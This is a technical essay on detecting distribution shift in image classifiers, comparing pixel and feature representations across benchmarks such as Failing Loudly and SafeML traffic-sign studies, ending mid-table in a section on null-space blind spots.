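If the pixels in the worked example are correlated, each of the 3,072 values can still have variance 1 while all the variation lies in k directions, each with variance 3,072/k. A shift of one standard deviation along one of these directions then exceeds the chance variation by a factor of 50/√(2k), which depends on the number of directions rather than the number of pixels. With k = 11, the factor is 10.7, the same as for data with only 11 coordinates. Adding independent sensor noise with variance 1 to every pixel, as much as the picture itself contributes, lowers the factor only to 10.6.

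But now suppose the shift changes one pixel by one standard deviation, or moves the images by the same length in some other direction. It still adds 1 to the squared distance between the means, while the chance variation has risen from 1.6 to 26. The shift is only 0.04 times the chance variation, compared with 0.6 when the pixels were independent. In general, by the weak-shift formula of Ramdas and colleagues, a shift of length ‖δ‖ exceeds the chance variation by a factor of

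n‖δ‖² / √(8 Σ λᵢ²),

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of the data. A few large variances dominate the sum, and in photographs these often reflect lighting and background. A change to the small symbol on a road sign can be decisive for the label and still disappear among them. The Mahalanobis distance would compensate, but it needs a reliable covariance matrix for all 3,072 values. Separate KS tests avoid the problem if the change is large at individual pixels, because the variance of the other pixels does not enter into them.

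The strongest statistical objection to using pixels is that much of their variance is unrelated to class, which matters more than how many pixels there are. Training tends to make differences between classes a main source of variance in the features h(x), so a shift that moves images from one class towards another is large there compared with chance variation.

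## Which reductions make the tests work

A dimensionality reduction turns an image's 3,072 pixel values into a shorter list of numbers before the test. It makes the test more powerful only if it keeps the shift and removes much of the other variation. The common reductions differ mainly in what they keep.

### What each reduction keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. It then represents each image by its position along the first K directions. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues used K = 32, which kept about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 3,040 directions hold the remaining 20%, and PCA removes any shift that lies entirely within them.

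A sparse random projection needs no fitting. It multiplies the D pixel values by a random table whose entries are +√(v/K) or −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v) each, and otherwise zero. (The paper prints v = 1/√D, which would make the probabilities exceed one, so the intended value must be √D.) For CIFAR-10, each of the K new values is then a signed, scaled sum of about 55 random pixel values. The projection preserves squared distances between images on average, but it also concentrates all their variation in K directions, so shortening the vector does not help by itself. In the earlier example of 3,072 independent pixels, the shift was 0.6 times the chance variation, and after a random projection to 32 values it would be less than 0.1 times.

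An autoencoder has an encoder φ, which compresses the image, and a decoder ψ, which reconstructs it. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖², and the test uses only the encoder's output. This objective favours content that covers many pixels, such as a large area of sky, over a small symbol on a sign. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder, whose encoder keeps its random initial weights. This encoder is another random map, but its convolutional layers respond to local patterns.

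Black-box shift detection uses the outputs of the classifier itself, either its softmax probabilities or only the predicted class. It comes from a 2018 result by Lipton, Wang and Smola on label shift. Let C be the table whose entry C_ij is the probability of predicting class i for an image of class j. Under label shift each class looks the same as before, so C does not change, and the proportions of predicted classes are

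q(ŷ) = C q(y).

If C has an inverse, any change in the class proportions also changes the proportions of predictions. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of each of two classes right. When the first class goes from 50% to 70% of the images, its share of the predictions goes from 50% to 66%. A classifier that got only half of each class right would predict each class 50% of the time whatever the mix, and its table C would have no inverse. There is no such guarantee for covariate shift, which the outputs reveal only if it affects the classifier's predictions or its confidence in them.

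A domain classifier is a separate network trained to tell reference images from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues trained one on half of each set and used a binomial test to check whether its accuracy on the other half differed from 50%. In principle it can learn any difference between the sets, but it needs enough training examples and leaves only half the images for the test.

All these maps can give different images the same output, so it is easy to construct a shift that they miss. Rabanser and colleagues speculated that such shifts would be extremely rare unless an adversary designed them, but PCA can miss an ordinary change too.

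### A shift that PCA discards

Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a road sign have the values a = L + c and b = L − c. L is the lighting, and c is half the contrast between the symbol and its background. In the reference set, L has a standard deviation of 1, c has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are independent. The principal directions are

u = (a + b)/√2 = √2 L and v = (a − b)/√2 = √2 c.

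The variance is 2 along u and 0.02 along v, so u accounts for 99% of the total. PCA with K = 1 keeps u and discards v.

Now the signs fade, and the average contrast c falls by 0.1. If all the values are Gaussian, the true KS gaps are as follows.

| Variable tested | Shift in standard deviations | KS gap |
|---|---|---|
| u, which PCA keeps | 0 | 0 |
| Either pixel | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| v, which PCA discards | 1 | 0.38 |

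With 100 images in each set, the critical gap is about 0.2. A test on v would almost always detect the fading, and a test on the two pixels would usually miss it. A test on u would raise an alarm only at the false-alarm rate, however many images were used. If the lighting had changed by one standard deviation instead, u would have the gap of 0.38 and PCA would not have hurt the test. Keeping a large share of the variance therefore does not guarantee that PCA keeps the shift.

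### The Failing Loudly benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues compared the reductions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier. They simulated ten shifts in the test images:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (three shifts)
- rotation, sideways movement and zoom at three strengths, up to 90 degrees of rotation (three shifts)
- adversarial changes, made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases a classifier's loss
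- "knock-out", the removal of images of class 0
- a medium rotation, movement and zoom combined with a knock-out
- the same medium image change in a window that contains only class 0.

They varied the share of affected images between 10%, 50% and 100%, and used five random splits of each dataset. Each figure below is therefore the share of 300 comparisons in which the test raised an alarm at the 5% level, so a difference of 0.01 is three comparisons. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

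| Representation | Separate tests, 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD, 100 images | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Sparse random projection | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
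| Softmax probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Predicted class | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 | – | – |

The separate tests are KS tests with the Bonferroni correction, except for a chi-squared test for the predicted class and a binomial test for the domain classifier.

PCA improved detection little. It reduced each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 32, but with 1,000 images the detection rate was 0.54 with or without PCA. With 10,000 images PCA did worse than raw pixels, probably because a sample of that size can reveal changes in the directions that PCA discards. PCA helped MMD in small windows, but no longer did at 1,000 images. These results fit the earlier calculation that the Bonferroni correction reduces power only slightly, even for thousands of pixels.

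The softmax probabilities scored highest in the separate tests, at 0.70 with 1,000 images. The predicted class alone scored 0.46, less than raw pixels, so the classifier's confidence held much of the useful evidence. With MMD, however, softmax had the lowest score at 1,000 images, probably because most softmax probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the probability of "cat" for pictures of ships rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.001, the KS gap can be large because it depends only on the order of the values, but the two sets of vectors are almost identical under a Gaussian kernel.

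*Failing Loudly* got its best results from the softmax output, which supports the broader idea that a representation trained for the task can beat both pixels and generic compression. The paper is sometimes taken as support for measuring distances in the penultimate layer, h(x), but Rabanser and colleagues did not test that layer. The network computes the softmax output from h(x), so the output cannot contain any evidence that h(x) lacks.

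The gains also depended on the kind of shift. The next table gives detection rates at 1,000 images for the best representation under each test.

| Shift | Softmax, KS tests | Untrained autoencoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Large image change | 0.97 | 0.87 |
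| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Medium image change, only class 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest difference was for adversarial changes, which are designed to affect a classifier's output while barely changing the pixels. Softmax was slightly worse on medium and large noise. Even with 10,000 images, it detected small noise in only 10% of comparisons.

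### Alarms over harmless shifts

These detection rates count every alarm over a real shift as a success, even if the shift is as harmless as the rotation of the objects described earlier, from the COIL-100 collection. When Rabanser and colleagues shuffled the angles between the two sets of those objects, the tests correctly found no shift, so they had been responding to the change of angle.

To judge how harmful a shift was, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the new data and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. Someone has to label these images, but they found that a good estimate needed only about one label per 100 to 1,000 images. One conference reviewer considered this part of the paper preliminary and asked for a discussion of when it fails. The same reviewer found it odd that the main results seemed to average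 over MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The 2026 reproduction

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran three of the benchmark's methods and reported the two datasets separately. The methods were KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on sparse random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.030 to 0.053 on average, depending on the method. The difference was only 0.007 for KS on pixels at 10,000 images and for MMD at 1,000.

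The largest differences were for random projections. At 1,000 images, the reproduced rate was 0.137 lower (about 0.41 instead of 0.55), and Pullu and colleagues could not fully explain why. If the lower figure is right, the KS tests did clearly worse with random projections than with raw pixels. Pullu and colleagues did not rerun PCA or softmax, so their results do not confirm which method did best in the benchmark.

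At 1,000 images, the breakdown includes these detection rates.

| Shift | Dataset | KS, pixels or projections | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image change and class change together | MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| Image change and class change together | CIFAR-10 | about 60% | about 60% |
| Knock-out | MNIST | at most 27% | 60% |
| Knock-out | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 27% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 7% |

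Each adversarial figure comes from 15 comparisons, so 7% is a single alarm, about what chance would produce without any shift. Softmax did far better in the original benchmark. Its rate of 0.83 for adversarial changes means 25 alarms in 30 comparisons, 15 on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, so it must have detected at least 10 of the CIFAR-10 cases. Adversarial changes are the benchmark's clearest example of a harmful shift that is almost invisible in pixel space but visible in the network's output. They are also a favourable case for the output, because the attack uses a classifier's gradients.

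When noise affected every image, the median p-value for KS on pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 images, whereas MMD needed 1,000. This is probably partly because the corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so even faint noise there can produce a large KS gap. MMD needed fewer images to detect knock-outs. When all the images of class 0 were missing, its median p-value fell below 0.05 with 500 images, while KS on pixels needed 10,000.

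### Tests on the last hidden layer

Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, did run their tests on the penultimate layer. Their first statistic compares the average feature vectors of two samples of n and m images:

S = [nm/(n + m)] ‖h̄_X − h̄_Y‖².

Comparing the average features of two samples is MMD with a linear kernel, so for a fixed network it misses any change that leaves those averages the same. A permutation test gives the p-value. The calculation takes little compute because the network processes each image only once.

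Their second statistic also rescales the difference by the covariance of the features, as the Mahalanobis distance does. To keep the covariance matrix reliable in small samples, they first apply PCA and keep √((n + m)/2) directions, which is ten when each sample has 100 images. They fit PCA on both samples together, so a large shift adds variance along its own direction and makes PCA more likely to keep that direction.

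New tests using features from a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet had considerably more power than kernel tests without the network to distinguish photographs of two similar aircraft families, the Boeing 737 and the 747. The same was true for faces with positive and negative expressions, although ImageNet photographs look very different from those portraits. Across all the experiments, which included audio and brain scans, the new tests' rate of missed differences was up to 35 percentage points lower than the closest competitor's. A linear kernel on the features also did better than a Gaussian one.

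The experiment on dog breeds separates the effect of the network's training from that of its architecture. Kirchler and colleagues trained a six-layer network to classify 118 breeds, then used its features to distinguish two breeds it had never seen, the Irish wolfhound and the Scottish deerhound. They also trained, on the same 118 breeds, an autoencoder whose encoder had the same architecture. Tests on the classifier's features had much higher power than tests on the autoencoder's features, which still beat the kernel tests. The breed and aircraft experiments changed what the images showed. They measured only the power of the tests, not whether any classifier made more mistakes.

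*Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) reports an even tighter comparison, using one encoder architecture with the same initial weights throughout. On retinal scans, the test had a power of 0.057 with random weights, 0.052 after training as a pixel autoencoder, and 0.371 after training to maximise the test's power. The false-alarm rate was about 5%, so the first two figures are no better than chance. On a digit dataset, the figures were 0.204, 0.200 and 0.380. Learning to reconstruct pixels did not improve on random weights in either case, just as the trained autoencoder in *Failing Loudly* did no better under MMD than the untrained one. But training for power requires examples of the shifted images, which an operator does not have before the shift occurs.

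When a test on features raises an alarm, the operator will want to know why. In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) remove one image at a time and record how much S falls. When they compared 200 squares with a mixture of 40 squares and 160 ellipses, the ellipses tended to raise S and the squares in the mixture tended to lower it, as expected. To find which part of an image is responsible, they trace the gradient of S back to the last convolutional maps, where positions still correspond to regions of the image. This gives feature tests some of the ability to locate a change that pixel tests already have.

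### Softmax against features on ImageNet

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compares softmax probabilities with penultimate features of the same classifier, which *Failing Loudly* does not do. It tests three networks trained on ImageNet, using adversarial changes, noise, rotation, zoom and two collections of unusual photographs. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet50. These measure how well each method ranks shifted windows above unshifted ones.

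| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, softmax | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| KS, features | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| MMD, softmax | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| MMD, features | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Coverage | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For large windows, KS on softmax was again clearly better than KS on features. For windows of 10 images, features did better than softmax under both tests. MMD is at a disadvantage in this table because its computational demands limited it to 1,000 reference images, while KS used 49,000.

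The number of values does not explain why softmax did better in large windows. ViT-T, a small vision transformer and one of the other networks, has 192 features and 1,000 softmax probabilities. With 1,000 images, KS still had an AUROC of 0.98 on the softmax probabilities, compared with 0.84 on the features.

The averages also hide large differences between shifts. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. With 20 of these photographs, KS on ResNet50's features had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.70 on its softmax outputs. Evidently, an unfamiliar object can have unusual features and still produce ordinary-looking probabilities. But when Bar-Shalom and colleagues zoomed the images out to 90%, softmax reached 1.00 with 1,000 images, while the features scored 0.41, no better than chance.

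That zoom lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, so an operator who cares only about mistakes might not mind missing it. But the features were also worse than softmax at detecting a more harmful shift, a faint adversarial change that lowered accuracy by 5.2 points (0.71 against 1.00). These figures come from 15 random splits, so small differences between them mean little.

The coverage method in the last row is Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own. It reduces each image to a single number, the classifier's confidence, which they define as one minus the entropy of the softmax probabilities. It then works as follows:

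1. On the reference set, choose ten confidence thresholds, each of which a known share of images exceeds.
2. For each threshold, calculate a lower bound that this share should almost never fall below without a shift.
3. In each window, count the images above each threshold and add up any shortfalls below the bounds.
4. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds the average shortfall significantly above zero.

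The monitor needs to store only the thresholds and bounds, not the reference images. With a simulated reference set of a million images, a check took about half a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for KS on softmax. However, the method responds only to falling confidence, so it raises no alarm if a shift makes the classifier more confident, even if the new predictions are wrong.

Softmax outputs and features are good at detecting different shifts, so an operator can monitor both. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes such a system for chest X-rays, retinal images and other scans. The system tests the diagnostic network's softmax outputs and runs MMD on encoder features that PCA has reduced to 32 values. Some of the encoders were trained without labels, so their features do not depend on the diagnostic task.

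### Recent tests on CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1 is a harder and more natural case than simulated shifts, which can be unrealistically large or simple. Researchers collected its 2,031 images later to imitate CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, yet classifiers are often less accurate on them.

Santoro and Panaretos (2025) mention no feature extractor in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, so they apparently ran their tests on pixels. Their test uses a kernel to map the images into a larger space, then compares their means and covariances there. It detected the difference between the datasets 82% of the time with 1,000 images from each, and 21% of the time with 250. With 1,000 images, a version of MMD that also takes the covariance into account reached 78%, and one that only combines several bandwidths reached 29%.

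Other researchers learn a space specifically for the test. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) uses a deep kernel, which compares images through a convolutional network. Training uses 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 images and at least as many from CIFAR-10, and maximises the estimated MMD² relative to its standard deviation. The test runs on the remaining images. CIFAR-10 is far larger than CIFAR-10.1, and using more of its images increased the power. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reports power close to one on the same two datasets, higher than deep-kernel MMD and tests based on domain classifiers.

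*AutoSciDACT* (2025) tests a window of 1,500 CIFAR-10.1 images against a reference set of 8,500 CIFAR-10 images in the embedding space of a trained encoder. The narrowest kernel gave a difference of 2.2 standard deviations, and the wider ones gave more than ten.

The difference looks much clearer in the encoder's space than in pixel space, but the sample sizes and tests also differ, so it is hard to say how much the space contributed. The choice of test clearly matters, since Santoro and Panaretos found results from 29% to 82% across tests on what were apparently the same pixels. That range is wider than the gap between any two representations in *Failing Loudly* at 1,000 images.

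## The traffic-sign comparison of pixels and features

For traffic signs, the claim that network features separate errors better than pixels comes from work on SafeML. Researchers at the University of Hull, the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) and elsewhere introduced this monitoring method in 2020. *Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. According to its documentation, SafeML's code is an experimental research implementation, "not a safety certification", and its thresholds and window sizes need validation for each system.

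### From input variables to traffic signs

In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed storing the cumulative distribution of every input variable for each class in the training data. When the classifier is in use, the system collects new data in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and measures the distance between their distributions and the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's predictions. If it is larger, the system collects more data or hands over to a person.

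They tested the method on artificial datasets with two variables and on simulated attacks on a computer network, but not on images. On one artificial dataset, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance predicted the lowest accuracy of each of four classifiers to within 0.07. For a fifth, a linear classifier, it predicted 0.77, but the lowest accuracy was 0.51.

Only experiments support SafeML's link between distance and error, because its mathematical argument covers a different case. The argument starts from two overlapping classes separated by a threshold, where a larger gap between their cumulative distribution curves means fewer errors. SafeML compares training data with new data, where a larger gap is supposed to mean more errors.

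Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues applied the method to German traffic signs in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2021). Each image was 30 by 30 pixels, giving 900 red, 900 green and 900 blue values, and they compared the distributions position by position. Their network correctly classified 435 of the 450 test images of the 60 km/h sign. For this sign, the Wasserstein distances were largest in the middle of the image and smallest in the blue values.

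Aslansefat and colleagues kept only distances with a p-value below 0.05, which removed much of the background from the map. But at that threshold, about 135 of 2,700 separate tests would pass by chance even without a shift. Comparing pixels by position also requires every sign to be in the same place in its image. They planned to avoid this by using a middle layer of the network.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, studied how to choose the window size and the threshold, which the earlier papers had left to the user. Using data from a driving simulator, they calculated with a power analysis that they needed 91 samples. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. They initially set the threshold to the distance between misclassified data and the training data, then raised it in small steps to find a good balance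 between detections and false alarms.

Farhad and colleagues' traffic-sign network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they excluded one class of sign, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. A suitable threshold then separated correct from incorrect classifications completely, but most of the errors were images of the excluded class. They had already switched from pixels to last-layer features for this test, without comparing the two.

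### The 2023 experiment

Farhad and colleagues made the comparison in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, using the 12-layer network whose accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 64% on the half-corrupted test set. They added fog to three-quarters of the corrupted images and frost to three-quarters, so half of the corrupted images had both.

The researchers took 100 features from what they call the last layer. A network for 43 kinds of sign normally ends in 43 scores, so the features probably come from the penultimate layer. They expected single pixels to describe an image poorly, and using the classifier's own features avoided training a separate autoencoder. They then used PCA, mainly to speed up the calculation, and kept 11 components, enough to retain at least 85% of the variance. Finally, they calculated a one-variable distance for each component and averaged the results.

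Their resampling method produced the same window size for the KS, Anderson-Darling and Epps-Singleton tests, and they chose 50 images.

Farhad and colleagues compared pixels and features in only two plots. Distances calculated from individual pixels differed slightly between correct and incorrect batches, and distances calculated from the 11 components differed more. They thought pixels might still be enough to separate the shifted data.

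### From a distance to a rejected window

The paper's main contribution is a function that converts a distance into an estimated error rate. Farhad and colleagues fitted it by mixing correctly and incorrectly classified images into batches with accuracies from 0 to 100% and measuring each batch's distance. Only this calibration needs labels. In use, the monitor rejects a window if the estimated error rate exceeds a limit, which they set at 0.5.

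They calibrated the curves on fog and frost, then tested them on separate images with three pairs of corruptions. Frost and fog were familiar, frost and snow were partly new, and motion blur and defocus blur were wholly new. Each cell below gives three counts of windows:

- rejected
- falsely rejected, because fewer than half of the predictions were wrong
- missed, because the monitor accepted the window although more than half of the predictions were wrong.

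| Distance | Familiar | Partly new | Wholly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 11, 0, 1 | 14, 7, 3 | 13, 5, 0 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 9, 3, 2 | 12, 6, 2 | 15, 7, 0 |
| Anderson-Darling | 10, 4, 2 | 16, 10, 2 | 15, 7, 0 |
| Wasserstein | 14, 7, 2 | 20, 13, 1 | 16, 8, 0 |
| DTS (a weighted Wasserstein distance) | 17, 9, 1 | 19, 14, 3 | 23, 17, 1 |
| Epps-Singleton | 11, 4, 1 | 10, 6, 4 | 16, 9, 0 |

Under familiar corruptions, the KS monitor rejected 11 windows, all bad, and missed one bad window. Under partly new corruptions, 7 of its 14 rejections were false and it missed three bad windows. Under wholly new corruptions, 5 of its 13 rejections were false and it missed no bad windows.

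All six distances produced more false rejections under new corruptions than under familiar ones. The totals were 27 for familiar corruptions, 56 for partly new and 53 for wholly new. This is probably because the curves describe how distance relates to error only for fog and frost. If blur moves the features as far as fog does but causes fewer mistakes, the curve overestimates the error rate. Missed windows totalled 9, 15 and 1, in the same order, so nearly all the monitor's errors were false rejections when both corruptions were new.

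The perfect score for KS under familiar corruptions is doubtful. The number of bad windows should equal the rejected windows, minus the false rejections, plus the missed windows. This total should be the same for every distance if all were tested on the same windows, but it is 8 for three of the distances, 9 for two and 12 for KS. If there were 8 bad windows, KS's 11 rejections and one miss would mean four false rejections, not zero. Either the windows differed or the table contains a mistake.

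### What the windows contained

Most of the test windows seem to have been similar. There were at least 517 windows with familiar corruptions, because Farhad and colleagues also tried SafeML's older thresholds on them and the one for the Wasserstein distance rejected that many. If each window were a random draw of 50 images from a test set on which the classifier was 64% accurate, it would contain 18 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Among 517 such windows, about 8 would have more than half their predictions wrong by chance, and about 118 would have more than 40% wrong. The published counts imply 8 or 9 windows over the 50% limit for five of the six distances, and mostly between 104 and 142 over the 40% limit.

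The bad windows were therefore probably unlucky draws with slightly more corrupted images than the rest. The test was demanding because the monitor had to distinguish windows with 24 mistakes from windows with 26. A rejected window with 24 mistakes counts as a false rejection, although most drivers would accept that alarm. But the test does not show how the monitor would perform on an entirely clear day or in continuous fog. Farhad and colleagues mention the limited range of accuracies in the evaluation set.

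The 5 to 7 false rejections by KS look less serious as a share of all windows, about 1% if the other two sets were as large as the familiar one.

At the 40% limit, the new KS curve rejected 139 windows, 16 of them falsely, and missed 15. The older KS threshold rejected 89, 72 of them falsely, and missed 97. After retuning, the older threshold rejected none. It had originally been set for an excluded class of sign, whereas the new curve was calibrated on the same fog and frost used in the test, so much of the improvement may come from the calibration data.

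None of these counts compare features with pixels, because the monitor used the reduced features throughout.

### What the pixel and feature plots support

The plots are evidence that, for this network and these corruptions, 11 feature components separated the batches more clearly than raw pixels did. But Farhad and colleagues give no summary number for either gap, and a wider gap on a plot does not necessarily mean better separation, because Wasserstein distances grow with the scale of the values. A useful summary would divide the gap by the variation between batches of the same kind, or give the AUROC for ranking incorrect batches above correct ones.

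It is also unclear how much the plots reflect classification errors rather than image corruption. If the network did as well on the clean test images as on the validation images, about 99% of its errors would be on corrupted images, but only 22% of its correct predictions would be. A batch of 50 incorrect predictions would then contain about 50 corrupted images, and a batch of 50 correct ones about 11. A simple fog detector could separate these batches without any information about the classifier. Testing whether a distance tracks errors would require comparing correct and incorrect predictions on images with the same amount of fog.

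The wider gap has at least two possible causes, because Farhad and colleagues replaced pixels with features and also applied PCA only to the features. PCA could widen the gap by itself. When many of the 100 features respond to the same pattern, that pattern counts many times in an average over features. After PCA, each uncorrelated direction counts once in an average of KS distances. This gives more weight to directions that few features share, which could widen the gap if the fog mainly affects such a direction.

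Farhad and colleagues also don't state which images they used to fit PCA. If these included foggy images, PCA would have been more likely to keep the directions in which fog moves the features. The study used only one dataset and one network, so we can't tell how much the result would vary if the network were retrained. They caution that their findings may not carry over to other data.

### A four-way comparison

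Separating the effect of the network from the effect of PCA takes four measurements on the same windows.

| | Without PCA | With PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Plotted in 2023 | Missing |
| Features | Missing | Plotted in 2023 |

The 2022 paper plotted features without PCA, but for a test that used an excluded class instead of fog, so the plot doesn't show how those features respond to fog.

Suppose the AUROC for ranking bad windows above good ones is 0.60 for plain pixels and 0.90 for features with PCA. If pixels with PCA reach 0.88, the network contributes little. If they stay at 0.62 while plain features reach 0.88, the network deserves most of the credit. If both missing cells come out near 0.60, the improvement depends on the combination. (These numbers are invented.)

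For the comparison to be fair, everything else has to stay the same:

1. Train the network, freeze it, and use held-out clean images as the reference set for all four measurements.
2. Fit PCA on clean training images only, once for pixels and once for features. Run it with 85% of the variance and again with exactly 11 components, because the two rules may keep very different numbers of pixel components.
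3. Use the same windows of 50 images, the same one-variable distance and the same averaging.
4. Set each threshold on separate clean windows, so that all four monitors have the same false-alarm rate.
5. Repeat the experiment with several newly trained networks and more than one dataset, and report how much the results vary.

The experiment also needs three sets of windows. Comparing clean windows with foggy ones tests whether the distance detects shift, and comparing windows with equal amounts of fog but different error rates tests whether it tracks the error rate. Windows with a slight brightness change that doesn't affect accuracy would show how often harmless shifts raise alarms.

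An untrained network with the same layers would be a useful fifth condition because it would separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Existing results don't settle how the comparison would turn out. In *Failing Loudly*, PCA helped KS tests on pixels with windows of 10 images but not with 100, and a window of 50 falls between these sizes.

### Later demonstrations

Fraunhofer IESE has since repeated the feature-based method with AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. Its *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) reports that corrupted traffic signs lay further from the training data than clean ones, whichever distance the researchers used.

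The follow-up, Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), again applied PCA to the penultimate layer and kept 85% of the variance. The researchers calibrated the curve on 1,500 batches of 50 images, then tested the monitor on photographs of house numbers. The estimated error rate was between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1.00 for ten batches of house numbers. The high estimates were right, since a sign classifier cannot classify a house number correctly, but this is an easy case.

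Fraunhofer IESE also tried a network that finds people in photographs. The estimated error rate was at most 0.15 on images from the network's own dataset and between 0.43 and 0.47 on street scenes from a different dataset. Fraunhofer IESE gives no accuracy for the street scenes, so those estimates could be far from the real error rate. Neither demonstration includes a pixel baseline.

### Street scenes and vehicle convoys

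In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist moved from signs to nuImages, a collection of street scenes from car-mounted cameras. They cut out the labelled objects, such as pedestrians, vehicles and barriers, and sorted them into 23 classes. They trained a version of AlexNet that accepts images of any size. Its accuracy on the test images averaged 91% across the classes, but was only 76% for barriers.

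For each class, the traffic-sign study measured the distance between training and test images with five statistics, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein. It describes distributions of the image data for each class but reports no distances on a network layer. The sign cut-outs differed in size, so their pixels had no common positions to compare, and it isn't clear exactly which values went into the distributions. The study therefore can't show whether pixels or features work better for detecting shift.

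Bergler and colleagues report a correlation between distance and accuracy. Barriers had low accuracy and a large distance, which they attribute to the many types of barrier in the class. Elsewhere in their discussion, they seem to say that the distance was larger even where accuracy was better, so the direction of the overall correlation is unclear. They drew their test images at random from the dataset's own validation images and applied no corruption. A correlation across classes may therefore only mean that varied classes are hard to learn, and it doesn't show that the distance would rise if fog lowered accuracy.

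Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), another group that included SafeML's first author, returned to pixel distances in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*. They simulated a convoy of automated vehicles that read speed-limit signs. For each sign, their monitor calculated the Wasserstein distance between the red, green and blue values of a single image and those of the training images in the predicted class. It marked the prediction as unreliable if the p-value for any colour was 0.01 or less.

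A Bayesian network then combined this warning with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to estimate the probability of a critical failure in sign recognition. In one setting, a warning raised that probability from 4% to 54%, enough to make the vehicle fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

The published table has ten examples. The monitor gave a warning for all six misclassified signs, but also for two of the four that the network classified correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is safe. The table isn't a reliable basis for estimating the monitor's error rate, because it has so few examples and they were selected with a focus on misclassified images.

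Testing one image at a time may itself cause false alarms. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than a whole class of photographs taken in different light. If the test treats its pixels as independent draws from the class, almost any photograph will look abnormal, including one that the network classifies correctly. A distance on the feature vector of a single image would avoid this problem, because each photograph, whether new or in the reference set, would then count as one draw.

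## Shifts that the last layer hides, and other layers to measure

Fog and frost changed the features of the traffic-sign network, so a distance between features could detect them. Some other changes don't affect the features h(x). If a shift only replaces images with others that have the same h(x), a feature test raises an alarm no more often than it would without a shift, whatever distance it uses and however large the window.

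### A shift in three pixels

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the exact condition for a linear layer. If the layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and z is a vector for which Wz = 0, then for any number λ

W(x + λz) = Wx + λWz = Wx.

The vectors z for which Wz = 0 form the null space of W. Any layer with fewer outputs than inputs has nonzero vectors in its null space.

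Suppose a layer computes two differences from a three-pixel image, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. Its null space contains (1, 1, 1), so its output doesn't change when all three pixels brighten by the same amount.

| | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|
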